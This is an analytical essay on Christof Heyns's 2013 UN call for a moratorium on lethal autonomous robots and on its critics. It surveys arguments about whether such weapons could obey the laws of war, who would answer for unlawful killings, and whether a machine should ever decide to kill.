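# Christof Heyns's 2013 call for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots, and its critics

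## What Heyns asked for in 2013 and who opposed it

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a United Nations Special Rapporteur, asked every state to suspend the testing, production and use of such weapons until governments had agreed on rules for them. He made the request in an annual report to the UN Human Rights Council, the *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), which used the name "lethal autonomous robotics" (LARs) for autonomous weapons that kill. By then the advocacy group Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty banning autonomous weapons outright, and several American lawyers had replied, or were about to reply, that the existing laws of war could deal with them.

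Heyns taught human rights law at the University of Pretoria in South Africa. As a Special Rapporteur, he was an independent expert who could make recommendations to states but not give them orders. Most of the work was writing to governments, visiting countries that agreed to a visit, and making public statements. In the year before the report, Heyns had travelled to Turkey and issued statements on death penalty cases in Iran, Iraq and the Gambia, among others. He took up robots, a seemingly odd subject for the office, because arbitrary killing is unlawful in peacetime as well as in war, and because he feared that the weapons would spread beyond battlefields, to targeted killing abroad and the suppression of demonstrations at home.

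Heyns's predecessor, Philip Alston, had raised concerns about robotic weapons in a 2010 UN report and asked for a group of experts to consider whether such weapons could comply with human rights and humanitarian law. Heyns said he was repeating and strengthening that proposal, to which he added the call for a moratorium.

The call for a ban came from *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page study that Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and published in November 2012. The two organisations asked all states to prohibit the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons" through a binding treaty and national laws. They concluded that such weapons could not obey the laws of war and would leave nobody clearly answerable for unlawful deaths. They wanted the ban in place before the weapons came into general use. They acknowledged that no fully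 autonomous weapon yet existed, though some military and robotics experts thought one could be developed within 20 to 30 years.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

People in this debate describe autonomy by the human's place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the machine fires only on a person's command, as the armed drones of 2013 did. With a human on the loop, the machine picks targets and attacks by itself while a supervisor watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the machine picks targets and attacks without a supervisor.

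Heyns noted that people always remain in a "wider loop", since they program the weapon's goals and decide when to switch it on. He also counted a supervised weapon as a LAR if it makes decisions in nanoseconds and its supervisor cannot access the information behind them, because the human is then in practice out of the loop.

His examples of weapons already in service show how blurred the edges were:

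- The Phalanx is a US Navy gun that detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft. The Navy first installed it on a ship in 1980.
- The Harpy is an Israeli "fire-and-forget" weapon that finds and destroys radar transmitters.
- The sentry robot that Samsung Techwin built for the border between North and South Korea detects people with infrared sensors. Human operators control it, but it has an "automatic mode". Human Rights Watch gave its armament as a machine gun and a grenade launcher, and its detection range as two miles by day.

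Heyns wrote that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, so he evidently did not think any of these qualified. The Harpy attacks radars, not people, but it finds its own target once launched, so it more or less fits the definition. Heyns did not explain why he excluded it.

The Phalanx caused more confusion. Human Rights Watch classed it as "automatic", meaning that it runs through a set routine in a structured environment, much as a robot arm paints a car. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), classed it as an existing autonomous weapon, using the US Department of Defense's definition, which includes weapons under human supervision. So a writer who says that autonomous weapons do not exist and one who says that navies have had them for decades may agree on the facts and differ only in their definitions.

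### The rules already in force

International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, bans some weapons outright and restricts how others are used. A weapon is banned outright, or "unlawful per se", if nobody can aim it at a specific military target or if it inherently causes combatants suffering that serves no military purpose. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, gave biological weapons as an example in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). A rifle is lawful, but a soldier who shoots a civilian with it breaks the law.

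Other rules govern each attack, whatever the weapon. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to verify the target and choose means that reduce civilian harm.

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state conducts its own review, and no outside body inspects the result. Heyns noted that nobody can oblige a government to publish it. The United States never joined the protocol but has had a formal review process since 1947.

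The Martens clause predates Article 36 and comes from an 1899 Hague convention. Where no specific rule applies, it keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Heyns and Human Rights Watch both relied on it. Schmitt and his colleague Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, argued in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that modern treaties had left very few situations for it to cover.

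### The terms of the moratorium

Heyns's central request, in paragraph 113 of the report, was for the Human Rights Council to urge every state to adopt a national moratorium on "at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use" of LARs. The moratorium would last until states had agreed on an international framework for these weapons.

Each government would thus bind itself without waiting for a treaty. The halt would have no set end date and would last until states agreed on a framework for these weapons. Heyns did not specify the framework, which could be a permanent ban or a list of conditions under which armies could use some of them. He thought it foreseeable that LARs could comply with the law in certain circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers. In the meantime, he put the burden of proof on whoever wished to deploy LARs.

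To start work on the framework, he asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a panel of experts from fields including robotics, military operations and philosophy. The panel was to take stock of the technology, assess whether existing law was adequate, propose how the international community should proceed, and publish a report within a year. (Paragraph 118 calls for states to adopt the moratorium "as described in paragraph 114", but this is an error, since paragraph 114 describes the panel.) Heyns also wanted states to be open about how they conduct their weapons reviews, even where they keep the findings secret.

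Heyns argued for stopping first and negotiating afterwards. He reasoned that before a technology exists, people know too little about its risks to regulate it well, but once it exists, vested interests may prevent them from regulating it at all. In 2013, governments able to build LARs were saying that they had no plans to use them. This did not reassure Heyns, who pointed out that armed forces had at first used both aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance.

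The list in paragraph 113 does not mention research or development. The omission seems deliberate, because ten paragraphs earlier Heyns had included "research (basic or applied) and development" among the activities that arms treaties typically restrict. Elsewhere he called the free pursuit of science a powerful reason not to regulate research in this area. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, wanted to prohibit development too. It is hard to say how much room the omission leaves for research and development, since Heyns invited states to go further with the words "at least", and it is difficult to develop a weapon without testing it.

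Heyns's press statement described the moratorium differently from his report. In the statement, released on 30 May 2013 when he presented the report to the Human Rights Council, he called for a global pause in the "development and deployment" of the weapons. *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots* (Wittes, 2013) reprints the statement in full. It quotes the list of activities to be suspended without the word "testing". The statement therefore made the proposal seem broader by including development and narrower by omitting testing. The report is the better guide to what he was asking states to do.

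### Who was answering whom

Schmitt, Thurnher, Anderson and Waxman were mostly criticising Human Rights Watch, though later accounts tend to list them as critics of Heyns. Schmitt's reply to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* came out in February 2013, two months before the date on Heyns's report. Anderson and Waxman's essay appeared in April and does not mention Heyns. Anderson explained in Opinio Juris' *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that they had rewritten and extended a shorter piece from 2012 to address the arguments for a ban more directly. Schmitt and Thurnher's article of May 2013 grew out of Schmitt's February reply and also criticised Human Rights Watch.

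Heyns drew on earlier work in the debate. He cited Schmitt's reply alongside *Losing Humanity*. For the view that autonomous weapons might make war more humane, he cited Anderson and Waxman's 2012 piece and a 2009 book by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

Two pieces from 2013 address Heyns's proposal directly. Anderson and Waxman responded to him by name in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a post on the national security law site Lawfare. Arkin did so in July, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*.

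| Author | Date | Directed at | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitt | February 2013 | Human Rights Watch | Against an outright ban |
| Anderson and Waxman | April 2013 | Human Rights Watch | Against a ban, and against a treaty of any kind for the time being |
| Lawfare (Anderson and Waxman) | Spring 2013 | Heyns and the ban campaign | Against the moratorium, and against UN human rights bodies taking the lead |
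| Schmitt and Thurnher | May 2013 | Human Rights Watch | Against an outright ban |
| Arkin | July 2013 | Advocates of a ban | Against an outright ban for now; for the moratorium |

Schmitt's opposition was the narrowest. He called the proposed ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense", and above all premature, because no such weapon had got beyond the design stage and a ban would rule out uses that might spare civilians. A pause would rule out less than a ban, so this argument applies only partly to Heyns's proposal. Schmitt and Thurnher went a little further, writing that until these systems were fully understood, it would be irresponsible to give up the chance to develop them. That would count against the pause in "development" that Heyns announced to the press, but less against the list in his report.

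Anderson and Waxman objected to much more. In their April essay, they called hopes for a multilateral treaty "regulating or prohibiting" autonomous weapons misguided. They proposed that the United States and its allies develop standards through their own weapons reviews, then persuade others to share them. Replying to Heyns, they granted that he had presented the opposing arguments better than most advocates of a ban. But they thought a moratorium would suffer from many of the same practical difficulties as a permanent prohibition, and they disagreed "strongly" with giving the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights a leading role. Anderson (2017) still questioned why anyone saw an urgent need for any treaty on weapons that were "thus far merely hypothetical", when states showed so little interest in one on cyber-weapons, which they had already used.

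Anderson and Waxman still agreed "entirely" that states should regulate autonomous weapons. They argued against waiting to see how the technology turned out, because designs and expectations become fixed early, which is close to Heyns's own reason for acting in 2013. Like him, they wanted governments to be more open about weapons reviews. They disagreed with him about who should write the rules and whether anyone had to stop work in the meantime.

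Arkin supported Heyns's moratorium, though people who know his research might expect him to oppose it. The US Army partly funded that research, and he had spent years arguing that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In the July essay, he called an outright ban premature and probably unenforceable but endorsed the moratorium, citing Heyns's report. He said he had told advocates of a ban that they "would be better served by a call for a moratorium", although he found even that hard to imagine happening. He also said he would not object if international society decided to remove these weapons from the battlefield.

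Arkin supported a slightly different pause from the one Heyns proposed. Arkin wanted to ensure that the technology "meets international standards" before anyone considers deploying it, which suggests that he would end the pause once robots were good enough. Heyns wanted it to last until states agreed on a framework. He regarded it as an open question whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person, however well it performs, so his pause might continue even after robots met Arkin's standards.

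## Whether autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war

Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that robots could not tell soldiers from civilians and so could not obey the laws of war. Schmitt and Thurnher replied that even if the first claim is true, the second does not follow, because the law usually allows an army to have a machine that cannot recognise civilians and only limits where the army may use it.

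### Weapons that cannot recognise a civilian

Their main example is the Scud, the missile Iraq fired during the Gulf War of 1990-91. Scuds were too inaccurate to hit a particular military target inside a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful. But Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert, and some Scuds did hit very large military bases without seriously endangering civilians. The Scud was therefore not unlawful per se.

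Schmitt and Thurnher argued that even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a combatant could lawfully attack a tank formation in remote desert, or fire from a warship far from any shipping route, because there would be no civilians for it to hit by mistake. An army could not lawfully use the same weapon along a road that carries both military and civilian traffic.

They attached conditions to this. The weapon must stay inside the empty area, either because its range is short or because an operator has programmed boundaries into it. It probably needs a time limit too, since few places stay empty of civilians for long. Reviewers must also judge the weapon by its intended use. An anti-personnel robot designed for cities is unlawful per se if it cannot tell civilians from fighters, even though it might harm no civilians in a desert.

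That last condition makes the test stricter than the Scud example suggests. But a government could get a crude robot through its review by saying that it intends to use the robot only in empty places. Intentions can change in wartime, and Iraq did fire its Scuds at cities.

Heyns accepted much of this. He thought a weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, but one that had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes might not. He asked whether states could permit such weapons in some situations and prohibit them in others.

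Heyns gave the hard cases more weight than Schmitt and Thurnher did, because he saw urban wars against fighters without uniforms becoming more common. Civilians lose their protection when they take a direct part in the fighting, and in such wars soldiers often have to judge from a person's behaviour whether that has happened. Heyns doubted that robots could interpret intentions like this. He also thought they would have difficulty recognising when a soldier was wounded or surrendering.

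### Choosing the less harmful weapon

Schmitt and Thurnher considered an often overlooked rule the key to the controversy. It requires attackers to choose the means likely to cause the least civilian harm, provided that they lose no military advantage by doing so. Suppose a commander could destroy a target with either an autonomous weapon or a remotely piloted drone. If the drone would harm fewer civilians, is as likely to succeed and does not put its operator at significant risk, the law already forbids using the autonomous weapon.

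The duty to take precautions also covers preparations for an attack. The attacker must switch on any sensor that would help identify the target. If a surveillance drone could first narrow down where the enemy is, the attacker should send one where feasible. If two targets are equally useful, the attacker must choose the one that puts civilians at less risk, such as a power line instead of a substation.

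The rule may also require a commander to use an autonomous weapon if it would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives. Heyns acknowledged this argument and compared it to the view of some human rights groups that armies with "smart" bombs should use them rather than less accurate ones.

How much the rule protects civilians depends on what "feasible" means. Schmitt and Thurnher took it to mean practicable in the circumstances, including the safety of the operator and the survival of the weapon. A commander could, for example, hold back the surveillance drone if it was more useful elsewhere. They admitted that the rule has "a fair degree of elasticity".

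Armies want autonomous weapons largely for situations in which the alternatives are not feasible because the enemy is jamming the radio link, events are moving too fast for an operator, or a human crew would be in danger. The rule would forbid little in those situations. It would mainly stop a commander from using a robot when a better-controlled weapon is available.

### Setting the acceptable harm in advance

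Software can help estimate expected civilian harm, which is one half of the proportionality test. US forces already estimate this harm from the weapon's precision and blast, the chance that civilians are in nearby buildings, and what the buildings are made of. Schmitt and Thurnher had no doubt that an autonomous weapon could do similar calculations.

The other half, military advantage, is harder, and they conceded that machines were unlikely to assess it well any time soon. Their solution was for people to assess it beforehand. They gave the example of a weapon that hunts tanks:

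1. A person decides how much civilian harm would be acceptable for destroying one enemy tank. Schmitt and Thurnher suggested that one civilian would generally be reasonable in intense fighting.
2. A programmer enters this figure into the weapon as a ceiling.
3. The commander considers whether the ceiling suits the current battle. If destroying a tank would not justify any civilian casualties, the commander lowers the figure or, if the weapon does not allow that, leaves it behind.
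4. When the weapon finds a tank, it estimates the likely civilian harm. If the estimate is above the ceiling, it does not attack.

In Schmitt and Thurnher's account, the machine only compares two numbers, and people make the proportionality judgement when they program and launch it. This is a good answer to Human Rights Watch, which had objected that nobody could program a robot to reproduce that human judgement.

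They would treat doubt about a target's identity in a similar way. The law presumes that a person is a civilian if there is doubt, which they interpret as enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. Software could raise or lower its estimate of the probability that someone is a combatant based on sensor data. A small body might indicate a child, while firing a weapon would suggest a combatant. The weapon would hold fire if the doubt exceeded a preset level. They expected such software to be very difficult to write.

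Presets can become outdated because military advantage changes, as Schmitt and Thurnher's own examples show. An attack on a command post that kills five civilians brings a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. A tank that is firing on friendly troops matters more than one far from the front. Schmitt and Thurnher suggested that future software could raise the ceiling for a large group of tanks, or for a tank heading towards the front. A sensor can detect those things but not that the enemy government is about to surrender, so somebody would have to send the weapon that information.

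Presets also become outdated, because programmers may base them on a study of how civilians move around an area, and civilians change their habits. Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that the decision to use a weapon generally becomes less reasonable as more time passes since a person last programmed it. Operators could update some weapons by radio, but probably not those working underwater or through jamming, so their last chance to exercise judgement over those weapons would be at launch. Yet the two lawyers had themselves given jamming as a reason to build autonomous weapons, so the weapons would be hardest to correct in some of the conditions where they would be most useful.

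Schmitt and Thurnher left this to the commander, whose decision must be reasonable given how changeable the battlefield is. Their point about time could equally support a fixed limit on how long a weapon may search for targets. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy went partway toward such a limit by requiring measures to ensure that a weapon finishes its attacks within the time its commander intended or, if it cannot, stops or asks for instructions.

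A ceiling on civilian deaths per attack also does not limit the total. A weapon that destroys ten tanks in separate attacks, killing one civilian each time, never exceeds a ceiling of one, but it kills ten civilians. Whoever sets the ceiling would have to consider the total as well.

### Arkin's claim that robots could do better

Schmitt and Thurnher needed to show only that a careful commander could use a limited machine lawfully, whereas Arkin hoped for a machine that would obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He gave his reasons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) and repeated most of them in his 2013 essay.

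The most persuasive reason to think robots could obey the laws of war is that they do not need to protect themselves. A soldier who is unsure about an approaching stranger may shoot out of fear. A robot could wait or move closer, and its commander could accept losing it. Arkin also expected robots to have better sensors, including radar that works through walls, and to combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Robots would not feel anger or seek revenge. In a mixed unit, they might also record and report crimes by the soldiers beside them.

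Arkin's example of human error was the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He attributed the error partly to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. The case is good evidence that people can misread accurate data under pressure, but weaker evidence that a machine would have held its fire, because a climbing aircraft is not necessarily an airliner.

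For a broader picture of how soldiers behave, Arkin relied on a US Army survey, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). Between late August and early October 2006, an Army team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. As Harben (2007) reported in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, commanders had asked the team to examine ethical behaviour for the first time, in order to improve training. Arkin quoted these results, among others:

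| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

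About 10 per cent of the troops said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have done so, which supports Arkin's point about emotion. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official said that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, which is difficult to reconcile with the 10 per cent who reported mistreating non-combatants.

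The survey shows that the human standard is low in some respects, but it gives little support to Arkin's claim that robots would do better. Its figures cover attitudes, beatings and property damage, not how often troops shot the wrong person. The survey is his best evidence of human failure, but it comes from a war against insurgents. Arkin wrote in 2013 that he did not intend his robots for that kind of conflict in the near term, but for wars between states and for narrow, well-defined situations.

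### The ethical governor

Arkin proposed a software safeguard called an "ethical governor". Programmers would turn the laws of war and a mission's rules of engagement into constraints that a computer can check. Before the robot used lethal force, the governor would check the action against these constraints and block it if it violated any of them.

Arkin also proposed a way for the robot to respond to its own mistakes, which he modelled on guilt. Sharkey and Suchman (2013), in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, described how it would work. The robot stores a single number, which rises each time it registers an ethical violation, and it relies on people to tell it about violations. Once the number passes a fixed maximum, the robot can no longer fire. In Arkin's notation:

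$$\text{IF } V_{guilt} > Max_{guilt} \text{ THEN } P_{l\text{-}ethical} = 0$$

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, and Lucy Suchman, a sociologist of technology, compared this to a thermostat switching off the heating. They thought "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name for it than "guilt". They worried that words like "guilt" and "ethical governor" would lead politicians and officers to credit the software with moral abilities it did not have.

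Arkin's laboratory had tested a prototype in simulation, and he called the work "baby-steps", far from anything an army could use. A simulation can show that the software blocks an attack when it should, given the information it receives, but not that a robot on a real battlefield would receive the right information.

Sharkey and Suchman's main objection was that a governor that forbids attacks on civilians is of little use unless something else can identify the civilians. They wrote that the sensors of 2013 could detect a human being but reveal little more. Better sensors would not be enough, because the law offers no definition of a civilian that a programmer could use. The 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Sharkey and Suchman expected some limited ability to discriminate, in narrow circumstances, within 50 years, and thought that human-level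 discrimination might never be computable.

Arkin had already conceded part of this. His 2010 list of "daunting problems" included building software that could tell combatants from non-combatants and translating treaties into rules that a machine could apply in real time. In 2013 he still counted recognising targets and people who were out of the fight among the "profound technological challenges". He thought robots would eventually outperform soldiers at obeying the law, "but not soon and not easily". The two sides therefore agreed fairly closely about the technology of 2013 but disagreed about whether its problems could be solved. Arkin saw no fundamental scientific barrier.

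Sharkey and Suchman also divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose and aim a weapon so as to limit harm around a target that someone has already decided to attack. The hard problem is to decide whether to attack at all. A strike might destroy its target and still set back the campaign by turning the local population against the attacker. They wanted an experienced human commander with a good grasp of the situation to make that decision.

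Schmitt and Thurnher also wanted a human commander to make the judgment, but earlier, when launching the weapon. They disagreed with Sharkey and Suchman about how much a commander can know at launch about the moment of the attack. The commander may know nearly everything that matters if the weapon will strike a known target within minutes, but launching one that will search for hours or days means approving a type of attack without having seen any particular one.

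Heyns took a position between Arkin's and Sharkey's. He accepted that robots would not act out of revenge, panic or prejudice, and added that they do not rape. He reported the argument that robots should only have to match the people they replace, "which is not always a very high standard". He also accepted that a robot can "shoot second", returning fire only once someone has fired on it. This would help with a stranger who may be an enemy, but not with a wounded soldier whom the robot has already classed as a target.

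Heyns weighed these advantages against the compassion, intuition and common sense that robots lack and people at least might have. Lawyers explain proportionality in terms such as "good faith" and the "reasonable military commander", and he thought it remained to be seen whether anyone could program these concepts into a robot. Even if robots could comply with the law, he questioned who would be responsible for their killings and whether legal compliance was enough.

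### The case for the weapons in 2025

In December 2025 the journal *Texas National Security Review* published *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a defence of autonomous weapons by Nathan Wood, who researches military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology. Wood (2025) took up Schmitt's argument that the law on distinction mainly governs how people use weapons. He could apply it to weapons that armies already had, and he noted that both old and new kinds were widely used in the war in Ukraine.

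Most of these weapons attack equipment, including radars, tanks and incoming missiles. Recognising a tank is much easier than recognising a civilian, although Wood granted that some anti-tank weapons might mistake farm or construction vehicles for tanks. He also argued that critics exaggerate what the law requires when the targets are people. Soldiers who surrender must show it clearly, for instance by raising their hands, and Wood wrote that machines can reliably recognise such signals. Against fighters without uniforms, a machine could hold its fire until someone joined the fighting. He admitted that it might fail to identify a lookout or a person directing mortar fire by telephone.

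Wood's central example is an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilian staff inside. The attacker can drop a precision bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. Wood expects the drone to kill three to five civilians, because it will sometimes mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. He stipulates that the headquarters is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The bomb would therefore be lawful if it were the only option, but the attacker must use the drone because it would kill fewer civilians.

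One might object that the drone singles out civilians and shoots them, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. Wood replies that the attacker is aiming at the headquarters in both cases, and that a bomb cannot distinguish between people. This is a strong reply to anyone who would accept the bomb and reject the drone, but it compares the drone only with a bomb, whereas Arkin claimed that robots could do better than soldiers. A team of soldiers entering the same building might well recognise a mop.

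The casualty figures are also invented for the example. Wood gives no measured error rate for any weapon in service. He says machines can already identify enemy uniforms about as well as soldiers can, but the two works he cites for this date from 2016 and 2020. To test Arkin's claim, researchers would have to give machines and soldiers the same scenes, with the same information and time pressure, and count how often each attacked a civilian or someone trying to surrender. Neither the 2006 survey nor Wood's example provides this comparison.

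Commanders also need such figures. Wood's argument holds only if the weapons are reliable and their mistakes are predictable to the people who launch them. A commander who does not know how often a drone mistakes a mop for a rifle cannot predict whether it would kill three civilians in that headquarters or all ten.

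## Who answers for a killing, and whether a machine may decide it

Heyns raised two objections that more accurate weapons would not remove. The first was that if an autonomous weapon killed someone unlawfully, there might be nobody a court could fairly hold responsible. He called this an "accountability gap or vacuum". The second, which later writers call the dignity argument, was that perhaps a machine should never decide to kill a person, even when the killing is lawful.

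### The candidates for blame

A robot is not a moral agent, so blaming it would achieve nothing. Heyns therefore considered who else might answer for a killing: the programmers, the companies that build or sell the hardware, the commander, the soldiers who deploy the weapon, and political leaders.

Under military law, the commander would be the first person considered responsible. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known that the subordinate planned it and did nothing to stop it, or if they failed to punish it afterwards. A robot resembles a subordinate in some ways, but it does not plan crimes and nobody can punish it. Heyns also doubted that commanders would understand a weapon's programming well enough to deserve a conviction for what it did.

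Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for the harm a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Heyns pointed out that courts had hardly tested this law on robots, and that probably no single person would understand how all the parts of an autonomous weapon interact. Victims would also have to sue in a foreign country, often without the money to do so.

Heyns argued that if every candidate for responsibility proved inappropriate or impractical, armies could use LARs with impunity, and that a weapon for which nobody can be held responsible should count as unlawful. He did not treat this outcome as certain, and he suggested remedies. States could assign responsibility for a weapon before using it, an idea for which he cited Arkin. They could fit the weapon with recorders and review the footage after every killing, whoever the victim was. They could also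 split responsibility between several people, amend the rules on command responsibility, or rely more on state responsibility.

Recorders on a robot might give investigators more information than they have after most killings by soldiers, but footage does not settle who was at fault. Naming a responsible officer in advance ensures that someone has to answer for a death. But if that officer took every reasonable care, a conviction would punish someone who had done nothing wrong.

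### Whether the gap is new

Schmitt and Thurnher held that people remain responsible for what these weapons do, because people program them, order their use and launch them. A programmer who set one to attack civilians would be guilty of a war crime. The title of Arkin's paper *The Robot Didn't Do It*, which Heyns cited, suggests that he took the same view.

This deals with people who misuse the weapon, but not with cases where everyone behaves properly and the weapon still kills the wrong person. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, explained that such accidents are not war crimes if nobody had the necessary intent or knowledge.

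Anderson and Waxman thought that critics put too much weight on criminal trials. In their view, trials are only one of several ways to get armies to obey the law, and the law protects people best when it binds a whole side through its planning, rules of engagement and weapons reviews. They argued that always requiring an individual to hold accountable could lead to more deaths if it kept a safer weapon out of use. They added that programmers would have to write difficult value judgements into code, which investigators could examine more easily than a soldier's thoughts.

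Heyns had also suggested putting more emphasis on state responsibility, so the disagreement here was smaller than it looks. The weakness of relying on states is that a victim's family would largely depend on an army to admit its own fault.

Heyns (2017) strengthened the objection in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, arguing that accountability is part of the right to life. A state violates that right by killing someone arbitrarily, and violates it again if nobody properly accounts for the death. On this view, fewer deaths cannot simply make up for less accountability. He also argued that people can fairly answer only for what they control. Spreading the blame widely would not help, because "if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is".

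Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, compared the responsibility gap attributed to autonomous weapons with the one that already exists. If a normally reliable missile malfunctions, or a soldier attacks a vehicle honestly believing it to be an enemy tank, nobody has committed a crime. Heller (2023) argued that autonomous weapons create a problem only if they widen this gap. He expected them to narrow it, because they would misidentify fewer targets.

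Bo agreed that the gap already exists but didn't think anyone has to accept it. It exists partly because the law mainly punishes intended harm and because armies regard some mistakes as inevitable. She expected AI to make it worse by adding people and steps to each attack. Her example was Lavender, an Israeli system that marked suspected militants in Gaza for attack. A source told *+972* magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male. It is hard to say that he decided on each attack, even though a human officially approved it.

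Bo also warned against blaming whoever is nearest. In some aviation accidents, people still blamed pilots after automated systems had taken over much of the flying. She wanted criminal law to take account of the whole chain, including programmers and perhaps the officials who review weapons. She expected future cases to depend more on whether people had foreseen a risk or failed to supervise the weapon. When she wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system.

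Heller is right about how present law treats honest mistakes, and Bo is right that states could change the law for soldiers as well as for machines. The accountability argument therefore supports reform better than it supports a ban, except for weapons so opaque that nobody can establish why they fired. Bo thought some machine-learning systems might make it impossible to prove causation in court, and Heyns's original conclusion still has force for those systems.

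### The dignity argument in 2013

Heyns wrote that if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, no other consideration can justify using them, even if they save lives on average.

The argument covers enemy fighters as well as civilians, a point Rosert and Sauer later emphasized in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019). They pointed out that campaigners who object only to the danger to civilians imply that it is acceptable for machines to kill soldiers, and that better technology could overcome that objection.

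Heyns believed that a human being has to make the decision to kill and bear the moral burden of each death. In his view, machines cannot do this because they "lack morality and mortality". He thought bearing this burden also teaches societies to avoid war, and gave the example of the leaders who founded the United Nations after the two world wars. The example is not very strong, since the leaders of 1918 had borne the burden too, and another world war followed about 20 years later.

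Heyns was more persuasive about mercy. Soldiers can be depraved, but they can also spare an enemy whom the law allows them to kill. A robot built to meet the legal minimum would never show more restraint than the law requires. He feared that armies would lose the possibility of mercy if they judged robots only by the standards set for soldiers.

### The "package" and the driverless car

Anderson and Waxman admitted that the moral objection was difficult to answer, because it rests on a principle that people either accept or do not. Their own principle was that any weapon must be able to comply with the laws of war. They argued that the weapon's reliability is what matters, and that whether the "package" is human or machine is not a deep moral question.

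They expected public opinion to shift toward their view. As driverless cars and surgical robots proved safer, people would trust machines with more life-and-death tasks, and might come to think it wrong not to use them in war. They also asked at what point a weapon becomes too autonomous. Automation arrives in small steps, they noted, and a machine may contribute far more to a decision than a person does long before it is fully autonomous.

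Heyns noted in his 2013 report that surgical and rescue robots affect whether people live or die, but that none of them decides to kill. In 2017 he discussed driverless cars, which may have to choose between hitting several people and hitting one. The designers of a car are trying to avoid hitting anyone, whereas the designers of a weapon intend it to kill.

This distinction works well for an enemy fighter but less well for a civilian whom the weapon kills by accident, because the designers presumably tried to avoid that death too. Yet Heyns thought that autonomous weapons treat accidental victims as objects even more clearly than they do their targets.

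Heyns made a better comparison with criminal courts. He thought people would refuse to let a computer impose a death sentence even if lawyers could not tell its rulings from a judge's, so they must care about something besides the quality of the result. Anderson and Waxman could reply that this reluctance, too, may fade as people get used to machines.

### From a question to a prohibition

Heyns, who died in 2021, devoted much of his later work on autonomous weapons to developing a definite answer to the question he had raised in 2013. In the 2016 book chapter "Autonomous weapons systems: living a dignified life and dying a dignified death", he wrote that drones had already made people physically absent from the battlefield, and that autonomous weapons would also make them "psychologically absent", because a computer would determine when to use force and against whom.

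The 2017 article went further and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, by which Heyns meant those without "meaningful human control". He drew on African human rights law, which, unlike the European Convention on Human Rights, recognises dignity as a right in itself. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights describes the right to life as protecting a "dignified life", and Heyns used this to argue that the right protects more than survival. He also worried about rich countries sending robots against people in poor ones.

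Heyns's main new argument was that whoever programs or activates an autonomous weapon approves killings in advance, without knowing the circumstances in which they will happen. He compared this to a mandatory death penalty, where the legislature settles the sentence before any judge has heard the case. He also cited a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law allowing the defence minister to have a hijacked airliner shot down.

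A person who is present can still decide not to kill. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler could have shot down a crippled Allied bomber and qualified for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted the bomber to safety instead. Heyns thought that the possibility of mercy gives people hope, and that fully autonomous weapons would take it away. He did not claim that such mercy is common.

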